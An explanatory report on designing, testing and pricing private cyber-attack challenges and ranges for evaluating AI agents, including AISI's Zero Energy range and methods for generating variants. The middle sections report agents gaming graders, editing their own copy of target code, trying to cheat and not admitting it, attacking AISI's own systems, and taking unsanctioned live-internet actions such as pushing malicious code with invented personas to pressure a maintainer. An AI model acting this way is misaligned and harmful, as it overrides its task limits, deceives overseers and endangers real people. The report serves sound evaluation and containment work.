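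Even objective checkpoints can mislead. An agent that passes two of the four on the invoicing site has only logged in and printed its own invoice, as any customer could, so it is still far from halfway to the flag. Another agent may find an unexpected route, skip checkpoints and still get the flag. Partial scores are therefore better for comparing models on the same challenge than for measuring how close a model came to a real attack. When AISI has hundreds or thousands of runs, Ghanem finds it useful to have an automatic grader summarise where agents get stuck.

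### Trial runs and transcripts

Before using the challenge in an assessment, the author tries it on a few models and reads the transcripts, the full records of each agent's actions and inputs.

If every model fails, the challenge may be hard or broken, or the models may have run out of budget. Running the reference solution in the same environment will usually show whether the challenge is broken. Budget is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance on AISI's ranges had not levelled off at 100 million tokens, so a trial with a small token budget can make a challenge look harder than it is.

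Hints are another way to investigate a failure. AISI sometimes has a person steer the agent between steps, which gives a rough idea of how close it is to a solution. If an agent solves the invoicing site as soon as someone tells it to look at the printable copies, it was able to exploit the flaw but had failed to find it.

Transcripts of successful attempts need to be read at least as carefully as those of failed ones. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* presents CTF-ABACUS, a system that checks whether an agent's recorded actions support the flag it obtained, and applies it to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 public challenges. Depending on the benchmark, the transcripts showed a working exploit for only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags. Counting only those solves lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed some of the rankings.

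Some of the remaining solves were legitimate. Some challenges let an agent read the flag without attacking anything, and an agent can sometimes derive a flag by reasoning. Of the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, human reviewers classed 115 as legitimately derived and nine as recalled from training. But even a legitimate solve is a problem for the challenge's author if it bypasses the skill the challenge is supposed to test.

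There seems to be no simple way to detect solves that lack a demonstrated exploit. CTF-ABACUS tested a detector that looked at the command that first revealed the flag. It picked out 28.2% of the solves with a demonstrated exploit and 29.0% of those without one, which makes it almost useless. The same command can be part of a real analysis or simply print an exposed flag, depending on what came before it.

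Reading whole transcripts by hand takes a long time, so evaluators use models to help. CTF-ABACUS uses two AI judges. When security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 runs, they agreed with 93.5% of the solves it had labelled genuine and 86.7% of those it had labelled undemonstrated. AISI has released two open-source tools for this work, Inspect Scout and Transect.

Comparing transcripts from different models also helps. If one model reaches the second customer's invoice in a strange way, this may reflect something about that model, but if four models all do it, the fault is probably in the website.

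### What a range adds

To turn the invoicing site into a range, the author has to build the rest of the company's network. The website now runs on a Linux server that outsiders can reach. The staff's Windows computers and a file server with the company's archive are behind a firewall. The second customer's invoice now contains a careless note from the support team instead of the flag. The note names the file server and the account that runs its backups.

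This note gives the attack a coherent story. Ghanem describes a similar example, in which a suspicious PDF in one part of a network reveals how other parts are arranged, and says a designer has to plan the range as a whole to get this effect. Because AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines, the designer can choose each machine's operating system, decide which machines can reach each other and run outdated commercial software fairly safely.

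The range also needs false leads, such as an old backup server that no longer holds anything useful or a document with an outdated password. Ghanem criticises ranges built for training people because they often leave the player little to do except exploit the intended vulnerability. In a real company, an attacker may chain several flaws together and find that they lead nowhere. An agent has to recognise the dead end, go back and use what it has learned somewhere else.

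Defensive monitoring tests whether the agent can do all this undetected. In the example, it would raise an alert if the backup account logged in from an unusual machine or a large file left the network. The author has to decide whether an alert ends the run, lowers the score or is only recorded. AISI's earlier ranges had no such defences. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI concluded that, as models improved, undefended ranges would no longer be enough to tell the best ones apart.

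The grader for this range would check whether the archive reached a machine outside the company. For an industrial range, Ghanem suggests evaluators may need to simulate the controllers that run the equipment, so they can see whether the agent affected it.

SOLVE does not cover most of this, so Irregular has drafted an extension. *Introducing SOLVE+* adds scores for reconnaissance, operational security (staying undetected), social engineering (manipulating people) and planning. It still produces an overall score, but Irregular warns that this may be misleading and recommends looking at the individual scores. For example, two scenarios could both score 7, one for its strict defences and the other for its many interdependent attack stages, and a model might do well on only one.

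The extra work has become hard to avoid. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that recent models had mostly saturated its single-task challenges, including those rated hard. None of the models Irregular had tried by then could solve its new multi-stage scenarios, although GPT-6 Astra later solved some. But a range has many more places where a mistake can go unnoticed, as AISI found with the misconfigured router in Zero Energy.

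### Faults that got past the checks

CAISI calls it "grader gaming" when a model causes the required effect without using the intended flaw, as GPT-4o and other models did on CVE-Bench. These solutions were concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks, which suggests those tasks had loopholes. The invoicing site would have the same fault if its grader accepted any sign that the second customer's data had leaked, because the agent could then pass by taking over that customer's account.

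Other attempts failed because the designers had anticipated them. On Cybench and CVE-Bench, some agents edited their own copy of the target's source code to remove its protections, presumably hoping to weaken the real target. This had no effect because the target ran on a separate machine. An agent attacking the invoicing site could edit its copy of the code in the same way, so the live site must not load anything from that copy.

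AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its explicit rules to reach the goal by a route the task should not allow. AISI used an AI monitor to check the transcripts of its cyber tests and found that every model had tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases.

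These are attempts at cheating, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand so that any that succeed do not inflate its published scores. It knows of no case that got past this review, but it may have missed some. Asking the models whether they cheated is not a reliable substitute, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

A broken challenge produces a meaningless score of zero, and with a persistent enough agent it can also cause a security incident. In the most extreme case in AISI's analysis, the institute had misconfigured a challenge so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

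A more serious incident became public a week later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges, with internet access switched on and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

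Faulty test design partly caused the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. Running a reference solution would not catch this type of fault, because the solution doesn't use the prompt. A human tester who had only the agent's instructions might have caught it. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

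OpenAI (2026), in its account of third-party tests of its models, notes that AISI's prompt identified the networks agents could attack and named several off-limits systems, but did not explain how agents could and could not use the internet. AISI had provided internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against real people.

OpenAI's account also covers a separate incident at Irregular, which had invented a target name for a CTF challenge without realising that it matched a real domain. Irregular meant the models to have no internet access, as their instructions stated, but a configuration error gave them access. One model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the test, and also found and used login details for the site.

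Either mistake would probably have been harmless without the other. An agent in an isolated environment could not have reached the real website, and an agent that was accidentally online would have had less reason to attack a stranger's website if nobody had owned the target's domain name. The author of the invoicing site can easily prevent the name clash by giving the fictional company an address with an ending such as ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. The author still has to confirm from inside the finished package that the agent cannot get online.

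Irregular paused the evaluations, added safeguards to its testing environment, and is writing a white paper on how to contain and run cyber evaluations securely. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run, and a review of how it designs evaluations. Internet access in a test now needs a specific justification. AISI also said it was adding checks that each task is correctly specified and its intended route works. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made the three changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

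Clearer instructions would probably help, but they are a weak safeguard alone, because AISI's monitor had already detected models breaking explicit rules. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises evaluators to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, give the agent limited permissions and short-lived credentials, and test the emergency shutdown before they need it.

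## What it costs and who can do the work

Evaluators rarely publish what they spend on private challenges. The best public figures come from contracts that governments have to disclose. Most of these contracts cover several kinds of work, so it is hard to tell what each step costs.

### What governments pay

In February 2024, AISI began a three-month contract worth £293,151 for cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice, according to Contracts Finder (2024), the UK government's register of public contracts. That summer, it hired the AI security company Gray Swan for four months at £440,000 to create non-public CTF challenges and a longer exercise simulating a complete attack. The price in Contracts Finder (2024) also covers tests of how easily attackers can get around an agent's safeguards.

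A later contract gives a clearer price for private challenges. AISI agreed to pay Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, £545,000 for CTF challenges between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025). Stotles' *prj_3902* lists the same contract under the title "Private Capture the Flag Evaluations". Neither entry gives the number of challenges. AISI's suite grew from 47 challenges in December 2024 to 95 in the spring of 2026, and if this contract paid for all 48 added challenges, each cost about £11,000. This is a rough guess, because AISI may have written some itself, bought some elsewhere or dropped old ones.

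Ranges appear to cost more. According to Contracts Finder (2025), AISI awarded £590,500 to Hack The Box, a company known for hacking training, for scenarios modelled on critical national infrastructure. A contract for scenarios modelled on company networks was worth £999,600. Contracts Finder lists that contract's supplier as "SpecOpsInc" of Seattle, apparently SpecterOps, the firm that later worked on Zero Energy.

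Both suppliers had to deliver networks and tasks that work with Inspect, AISI's testing software. For each task, they also had to supply a working solution, an automatic grader, human baselines and an estimate of the expertise needed. The two prices therefore include much of the testing as well as the writing, but don't appear to include running the ranges for years afterwards.

AISI has also signed larger contracts, but it is unclear how much of the money goes to cyber challenges. In July 2025 it hired Rethink Priorities' UK arm for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million. Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration* lists another contract, worth £2.3 million, to administer a fund that AISI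 uses to obtain outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities in general.

The European Commission is spending on a similar scale. Its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, planned a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. The lot for cyber offence was worth about €2 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. The Commission published the tender in July 2025 with an estimated total of €9.33 million, according to licitatia.ro's *Belgia* (2025).

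The Commission wants new evaluation tools that are private to it, according to the tender text in lrvalstybe.lt's *Belgija*. Contractors must also run workshops on risk, write a reporting template and monitor risks over time, so only part of the €2 million will pay for writing challenges.

### What each part of the work costs

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, has published one of the few prices for a single task. It offered outside authors $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, so a 20-hour task would earn its author $6,000. In an earlier call for submissions, METR asked for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take more than 20.

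METR based its pay on how long a task takes to solve, not how long it takes to write, so an author could spend weeks building a network for a 20-hour attack and still earn $6,000. METR also wanted tasks that are easy to check for bugs and loopholes, which is sensible but favours simple targets over complicated ones. It has since paused the programme indefinitely.

Testing is seldom priced separately. Computing can be fairly cheap. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so a dozen trial runs on a range of that size would cost about $2,000. Paying experts to read the transcripts and fix the problems they find probably costs more.

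Human baselines quickly get expensive as tasks get longer. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) used 200 purpose-written terminal tasks that each take a person one to 30 seconds, so one person could complete them all in under two hours. AISI estimates that its range "The Last Ones" would take a human 20 hours. Five full attempts would take 100 hours and cost $15,000 at a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour.

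Evaluators also have to pay for failed attempts. If only one expert in four can finish a task, getting one solving time takes about four attempts on average. METR recruits contractors and times them on its tasks, including cybersecurity ones, according to its *Contractor Software Engineers*.

A CTF challenge made of a few containers can run on an ordinary server, but a cyber range may need many virtual machines, and each agent needs its own copy. SpecterOps sells managed hosting that runs several copies at once, but its *Cyber Ranges for AI* gives no prices.

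An evaluator needs extra copies when it has a model for only a few days. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November. The model's 12 runs on Zero Energy took a median of 15.4 hours, and the fastest took 5.3. Together they must have taken at least 124 hours, so AISI could not have done them one after another in four days, which is only 96 hours.

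Maintaining a challenge involves choosing between keeping it realistic and keeping its scores comparable. The software in Zero Energy had only the security patches available before September 2026, so it was already slightly out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If AISI installs newer patches, it can no longer compare new scores directly with old ones. If it doesn't, later models may have information about more and more of the software's published flaws.

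### Why few people can build a good range

A challenge author has to understand attackers, networks and AI agents. A penetration tester may never have built a working company network, and a good systems engineer may leave a gap that an attacker would notice at once. Either may fail to anticipate what an agent will try, such as guessing the flag repeatedly or editing its own copy of the target's source code.

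Ghanem suspects that many realistic ranges never get built because the people with the right skills are busy defending real networks, and thinks this is probably a good thing. Even defenders often lack a realistic copy of their own network for testing, because they would rather spend their time securing the real network than keeping a copy up to date.

An industry already builds cyber ranges, but its experience only partly applies to testing AI models. Its biggest market is probably training people. Some other ranges were designed for the reinforcement-learning systems of the early 2020s, which struggled with different things from today's language-model agents. In a talk on AISI's approach in early 2025, Ghanem asked anyone with experience of building such systems to get in touch.

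AISI received 18 bids for its £5 million contract, 13 of them from small or medium-sized businesses, which is some evidence against a severe shortage of people who can do the work. But the contract covers much more than ranges, so many organisations could bid without having anyone who can build a convincing Windows network.

Specialist firms ease the shortage by having the same staff carry out attacks and design ranges. SpecterOps says its designers carry out such attacks in clients' real environments, and it describes its scenarios as "greatest hits" of techniques that worked there. This makes the scenarios realistic, but they mostly test known techniques. The firm offers dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones. A ready-made scenario is presumably cheaper, but if several customers use it, more people could leak it.

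Governments may also end up depending on the same few suppliers, as already seems to be happening with biological threats. SecureBio (2026) announced that it was part of the consortium that won the EU tender's lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. CAISI had earlier given it a contract for similar evaluations.

### The Zero Energy range

AISI, with help from SpecterOps, spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, helped review the security design. AISI had planted a weak route in earlier ranges, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no planted route.

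There was no reference solution to prove that success was possible, so if every model had failed, AISI would not have known whether the models were too weak or the network was secure.

The network had separate account systems for the company's corporate, management and research divisions. Administrators had a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and security software ran on the machines. The agent started on a Linux machine that could reach the network, with no login for the company's systems and no internet access. AISI told it to recover the administrator's password hash but gave it no advice on how.

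GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of the median time and cost. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it on its first use. Some news coverage contrasted the five months it took to build with the five hours it took to hack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares making a test with passing it. Comparing the models with human attackers would require human times on the same range.

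According to Zorz, the models got in by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. The work drew on cryptography, network protocols and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen agents do this in its earlier ranges, where a planted route may have given them less reason to try.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get the public versions to do. The misconfigured router also let the agents forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. This gave them an unintended way to reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside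 the network separately.

The test also had no active defenders. In a real company, a 15-hour attack would give a security team many chances to notice it, so the test provides little evidence about whether the models could stay hidden.

The hosting method also weakened the target. Some Windows protections did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines, so AISI turned them off. One of these was Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets, so its absence could matter in a test where the goal is to obtain a password hash.

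The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or legacy systems, so the agents had less to search but also fewer weak points to find. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. Zero Energy is strong evidence that the models can devise their own attacks from a good starting position, but much weaker evidence that they could break into a well-monitored company from outside.

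### How far AI models can do the work

If models can break into a network that experts spent months securing, they can probably help test challenges. An agent can search for unintended routes to the flag at any hour. In the Zero Energy runs, models used a router fault that remained after the range had been built and reviewed. A review of the security design might miss a mistake in one router's settings, but an agent attacking the finished network can find it by chance.

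An agent's failure is much less informative. If AISI had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to look for ways into Zero Energy, it might have concluded that there were none. A tester should therefore be about as capable as the models the challenge is meant for. That is hard to arrange when a challenge has to last for several generations of models, because the later ones don't exist yet.

Many authors can't use the strongest models for this work. Commercial safeguards may block or limit help with hacking, and OpenAI reserves the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security users, according to Thesis9. AISI's range contracts also barred suppliers from testing the task details on any model with logging, so that the model's provider would not get a copy. An author can use a model that runs on the supplier's own machines, but it may be weaker than the models AISI wants to test.

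There is less evidence about whether models can write good challenges from scratch. The Astra models can build tools and work out how unfamiliar services behave, which would help an author, and models can write ordinary code for a fictional company's website. But the author also has to choose a realistic threat, judge whether the flaw looks natural and decide what a success would prove. A model asked for a new challenge might also rework one from its training data, as human authors sometimes do with challenges they have seen.

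Zero Energy suggests that specialists were still needed in 2026. AISI gets early access to some of the world's best models, but it still needed five months and help from an outside firm to build a hardened range. It may well have used AI for parts of the work, but evidently not enough to make the work quick.

Models are already useful for narrower jobs, such as flagging suspicious transcripts for a person to check. They can also help produce many versions of an existing challenge, which saves labour compared with writing each one separately, provided the versions differ enough.

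### Cost per assessment

Whether a private challenge is worth its price depends largely on how many models an evaluator can test with it before models get too good at it or its solution leaks. A simple model divides the total authoring cost by that number:

**Cost per assessment = total authoring cost ÷ number of models tested before retirement**

Suppose a small set of challenges costs $22,500 to write, test and baseline. The cost per model is $1,500 if the evaluator uses the set on 15 models, but $7,500 if the evaluator has to retire it after three.

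Making challenges cheaper to write may not reduce the cost of each assessment if the challenges become outdated sooner. Suppose AI help halves the cost of the invented set to $11,250, but faster progress means that the set is useful for three models instead of 15. Each assessment then costs $3,750, two and a half times the original amount.

The cost of Zero Energy is not public. The £999,600 contract for company networks ended in April 2025, well before AISI tested the Astra models, and nothing in the notice connects it to this range. But if Zero Energy had cost the same, and AISI had retired it after the three models it has reported on, each assessment would have cost about £333,000. The model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, at roughly $2,000, would be a very small fraction of that.

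AISI does not plan to retire Zero Energy so soon. It expects to test other developers' models on it, which will spread the cost further. The next version will presumably reuse much of the existing network, so changing the starting point should cost far less than building a new range.

The formula leaves out hosting and upkeep costs, which grow the longer a challenge stays in use. It also treats every assessment as equally valuable. Another perfect score on Zero Energy would do little to show which model is best, but if it came from a different developer's model, AISI would learn that a second company had reached this level.

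## Generating and randomising variants of a challenge

Good private challenges take a lot of work to write, so evaluators want to reuse them. One way is to turn a challenge into a template and have a program fill in the changeable parts differently each time. With enough variants, every new model could face a test that no earlier model had seen. But the changes that are easy to automate leave most of the old solution intact, and deeper changes can break the challenge or make it much harder, so evaluators need to check the variants too.

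### From a new flag to a new challenge

The table shows six kinds of variation on the invoicing website, from the smallest change to the largest, for the case where a model has already seen the original challenge and its solution.

| What changes | Example on the invoicing site | What the model can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| The flag | The second customer's invoice contains a different random string | The whole attack, but not the old flag |
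| Names, ports and keys | The company, customers, invoice numbers and page addresses are new | The knowledge that the printable copies lack an ownership check |
| The code, but not its behaviour | Variables have new names, and extra functions do nothing | The whole attack, because the site still answers the same requests |
| The location of the flaw | The printable copies are safe, but a new spreadsheet export lacks the ownership check | The idea of looking for a page without the check |
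| The network | In the range version, the support team's note names a different server, behind a different firewall | The attack on the website, but not the route beyond it |
| Everything | A model writes a booking site for a clinic, with another type of flaw | General hacking technique |

The extent of the changes to a challenge is a poor guide to how much work they leave for the model. Rewriting a website's code can alter nearly every line, yet a script that solved the original would still fetch the new flag. Moving the site's printable copies to a new address takes one edit and breaks the script, but a model could repair the script in seconds.

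An evaluator who changes only the flag, the names or the wording of the code has effectively made a copy, because the old write-up still solves the challenge. Moving the flaw makes a new instance of an old technique. Changing the network layout makes a partial copy, in which the website stage is the same and the rest is new.

### Templates and random machines

Student competitions needed variants long before AI evaluators did, because teams copy flags from each other. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Burket, Chapman and colleagues, 2015) describes the system they built for picoCTF, which had about 3,000 eligible teams in 2014.

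Each challenge developer writes two scripts, a generator and a grader. The generator takes an instance number and a random seed and produces the files for one variant. For a simple cipher challenge, it attaches a fresh flag to a fixed phrase, picks a random number and shifts each letter that many places along the alphabet. The grader checks whether a submitted flag is correct for that instance. In most of the challenges, both scripts compute the flag from the instance number and a secret, so neither has to look it up. The organisers made 100 instances of each of ten challenges in advance and assigned them to teams at random.

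This made copying visible. Of the 127,412 flags that teams submitted for these challenges, 1,081 were wrong for the team's own instance but right for another. When a player posted solutions on YouTube, wrong submissions of that player's flag rose sharply, and the flag identified the leaker. An evaluator could trace leaks of a private challenge in the same way, by giving each recipient a version with its own flag. Burket and colleagues acknowledge that this does not stop people from sharing how to solve a challenge.

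They also built prototypes in which the underlying problem changed, such as a reverse-engineering challenge with a new set of input conditions each time. They left these out of the competition because they could not be sure the instances were equally hard. In their experience, such challenges are easier to generate for beginners than for experts. A beginner's challenge may state which attack to use, and a student can practise carrying it out again with different numbers. A hard challenge often depends on one surprising idea, which is no longer surprising once someone has seen it. This is a serious limitation for AI evaluators, who most need more hard challenges.

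Cryptography tasks are among the easier ones to generate automatically, and Random-Crypto (2025) is a set of tasks made this way. The generator chooses the key, so it can always compute the answer. But if every task has the same weakness, a model only needs to learn the attack once.

Security Scenario Generator (SecGen) randomises whole machines. Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues (2017), in *Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)*, describe how a teacher writes a scenario file that lists requirements. For example, the file might ask for one flaw that gives an outsider access to a user account and another that turns this access into full control of the machine. SecGen then makes three kinds of random choice:

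1. It selects modules that meet the requirements, such as a particular vulnerable file server.
2. It sets their parameters, such as port numbers and password strength.
3. It nests modules inside each other, for example by generating a flag, encoding it and passing it to the file server to leak.

Once SecGen has made all the choices, standard automation tools build the virtual machines. Its developers used it for university teaching and for a one-day competition with 59 students, in which no team found all 21 flags.

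SecGen had over 100 modules in 2017, but only 24 were vulnerabilities. If half of those gave outside access and the other half gave full control, SecGen could make 144 different challenges by pairing one of each. But a model that had learned the 24 flaws would have learned the main parts of every challenge.

### Rewriting code without changing its behaviour

A rewritten program can look completely different and still have the same flaw. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Gorzynski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such rewriting affects AI agents. Its tool, Evolve-CTF, turns a Python challenge into a family of 24 versions, including the original.

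Evolve-CTF can rename everything in the code, using programming jargon or random strings from several languages. It can insert loops, conditions, functions or comments that have no effect, such as a loop whose starting condition is always false. It can also insert a limited amount of all four. It can then run the result through PyObfuscator, a separate program that encrypts the text in the code and compresses it. Two options for renaming, six for insertion (including none) and two for obfuscation give 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 versions.

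The researchers used 16 public challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode, a set based on picoCTF. They chose challenges that slightly older models could already solve reliably, since making an unsolved challenge harder would teach them little. Thirteen configurations of nine models attempted every version five times, making nearly 25,000 attempts.

| Version | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
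| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed | 97.3% |
| Comments inserted | 97.0% |
| Loops inserted | 88.5% |
| All four types of insertion | 64.0% |
| Renamed, with all four types of insertion | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated, alone or with other changes | 22.9% to 28.8% |

Renaming made almost no difference, which is good evidence that these models did not depend on helpful names. The larger drops are harder to interpret because 97.9% of all failures came from running out of the 200,000 tokens allowed per attempt. When the code contained all four types of insertion, models made about twice as many tool calls as on the originals, mostly to search for the relevant lines. They would probably have solved more with a larger budget, so the lower scores partly reflect the extra tokens needed to search through the insertions.

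The average also combines results that vary widely between challenges. In three of the 16, the agent only has to run the supplied program, and models solved nearly every version of these, obfuscated or not. Assuming they always solved those three, their success rate on the other 13 was about 12% when obfuscation was the only change to the code. The models all dated from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

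Clutter is useful if the threat model includes it, as in a test of analysing disguised malware. On the invoicing site, it would make the challenge harder in ways mostly unrelated to access control.

### Planting new flaws automatically

Moving the flaw changes the attack itself, so the generator has to produce a flaw that works. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to do this for C programs, in order to test bug-finding tools.

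LAVA runs the program on an ordinary input and tracks where each part of the input goes. It looks for bytes that the program hardly changes and does not base decisions on. LAVA then edits the source code to save those bytes. Later in the program, just before the program uses a memory address, LAVA inserts code that adds the saved bytes to that address if they equal a particular number. Ordinary inputs still work, but an input containing the number makes the program read or write in the wrong place and crash. Because LAVA chose the number, it can supply an input that proves the bug is real.

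To read the flag in a CTF challenge, an attacker usually has to take control of the program, not just crash it. *AutoCTF* (Hulin, Davis and colleagues, 2017) therefore added bugs that let an attacker write to chosen parts of memory or redirect the program, along with a leak that helps to defeat a standard defence. In two programs of 239 and 364 lines, the system found 25,937 and 10,856 places to insert a bug. Those totals are a poor measure of variety, because the bugs belong to a few types and sit in a few hundred lines of code.

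The researchers ran a week-long competition with four generated challenges and four with flaws planted by hand in the same two programs. Preparing a generated challenge took about an hour, but confirming that an attacker could exploit it took several more, because someone had to write the exploit by hand. Planting a flaw by hand took between a few tens of minutes and several hours. Automation therefore saved some of the writing, but people still had to do the slowest part of the checking. The researchers estimated that a hand-made challenge for an earlier US government competition had cost roughly $15,000, so even this partial saving could be worthwhile.

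A generator can also leave recognisable patterns in its challenges. If every planted bug compares some input with an odd fixed number, a player can search for such comparisons and ignore the rest of the program. A player with two versions of the same program can look for the differences. Hulin and colleagues added decoy bugs that crash the program but can't be exploited, so that a search would turn up many candidates. A model trained on hundreds of generated challenges might still learn the generator's patterns, and its score would then overstate how well it finds bugs that programmers make by accident.

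Using real software as the target makes the setting more natural. *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) uses 14 flaws that the organisers of AIxCC, a competition for automated security systems, deliberately put into the web server Nginx. The model receives the affected source files and must write an input that triggers the flaw. A test program feeds the input to Nginx, and a sanitizer, a tool that detects illegal uses of memory, reports whether the expected error occurred. OpenAI's o1-preview triggered 13 of the 14 flaws and GPT-4o triggered five.

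Those models are now old, and the flaws and their solutions are public, so the benchmark is mainly of interest for its design. Its test needs no hidden string and can distinguish between types of memory error. The AIxCC organisers rewrote the project's revision history to remove clues, but the original Nginx code is also public, and a model that had memorised it could still compare it with the altered version.

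*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) used language models to plant flaws in real C and C++ projects, typically by weakening an existing safety check in one small edit. The altered project still had to pass all its own tests, since a flaw that broke normal use would be too easy to notice. A model also had to write an attack that worked on the altered version and failed on the original. The system produced 1,034 flaws that met both conditions, across 80 projects. It was built to train models to repair software, but evaluators could use the same procedure to make private challenges from their own projects.

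### Generated networks and the missing story

Flaws that can be exploited separately may not work in sequence. An attacker who can only read files on one machine can't use it to launch an attack that requires running commands. A firewall may also block a connection that an attack needs, even though the attack worked against the target in isolation.

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses model agents to test vulnerabilities both before and after chaining them together. The agents first attack 257 packaged vulnerabilities one at a time, recording what each successful attack required and what it gave the attacker. They succeeded on 239. The system then builds each candidate range by chaining three vulnerabilities across three layers of a fictional company's network, choosing them so that each break-in supplies what the next one needs. Finally, an agent that has the attack instructions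 tries to complete the whole chain. Of 1,840 candidate ranges, 1,148 passed.

Setting up a candidate and testing it for the first time took 16 minutes on average. AISI's Zero Energy took five months, but the two are barely comparable because every generated range is a linear chain of three publicly known flaws. Telling agents which flaws to use and giving them any necessary logins raised the best model's success rate from 20.1% to 55.7%. This may partly reflect what the model already knew about those flaws.

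Ghanem has a more basic objection to procedural generation. A generator typically combines a stock of attack steps into different paths. Each step may work, but the network is unlikely to have a coherent story. It is very hard to generate clues like the support team's careless note in the invoicing range, from which the agent learns about another part of the network.

If Ghanem is right, generated ranges test a narrower skill than they appear to. An agent could complete one by scanning for the next machine and trying known attacks, without working out what the company does or how its staff use the network.

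Existing generators partly address this problem. SecGen can store a fictional company's name and employees and use them in its websites, services and user accounts, so the machines at least appear to belong to the same organisation. But these details are only background and don't guide the agent's attack. RangeFactory makes the attack technically coherent, since each step gives the agent an ability it needs for the next. Its networks also contain up to about 50 visible machines and services, most of them background. Neither system directly addresses Ghanem's point about clues that an agent has to find and interpret.

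A language model could probably write consistent emails and documents for an entire fictional company, which would have been much harder for earlier generators. ARCeR already generates and deploys cyber ranges from plain-language descriptions. But according to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), showing that such ranges are more than "structurally correct but substantively limited" is an open problem. Much of the recent progress, as in CyberForge and RangeFactory, has come from models altering or assembling existing material. This is weaker evidence that models can design a convincing challenge from scratch.

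A compromise is to have a person write the story and a program vary the details. For the invoicing range, the author could keep the careless note and have the generator choose the server's name, the backup account and the irrelevant machines, as long as it also updated the note to match. This would preserve the story, but a model that had seen one version would look for the note in the next.

### Checking that every variant can be solved

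An author can test one challenge by hand, but not 1,000 variants. Each variant therefore needs an automatic solver, which is a version of the reference solution that reads the variant's details, carries out the attack and submits the flag to the real grader.

Testing a few instances of a challenge is not enough to rule out faults that affect only some of them. In one picoCTF challenge, the grader cut off the last letter of any flag that ended in "t" or "d", so it rejected correct answers for about one instance in 13. The organisers had solved several instances before the competition without noticing. Testing five random instances would have had a 67% chance of missing the fault, while running a solver on all 100 would almost certainly have revealed it.

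Models often generate variants that can't be solved. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-generated web environments could be completed. Those were ordinary web tasks, and hacking challenges have more ways to fail. Checking that the machines start up catches few of these failures. In one sample of 200 candidate ranges from Jiang and colleagues, 190 started correctly, but their agent completed the attack in only 120, including 31 that needed a second try with diagnostic help. When they chose vulnerabilities at random instead of matching them, 88.5% of the ranges started correctly but only 4% were solvable.

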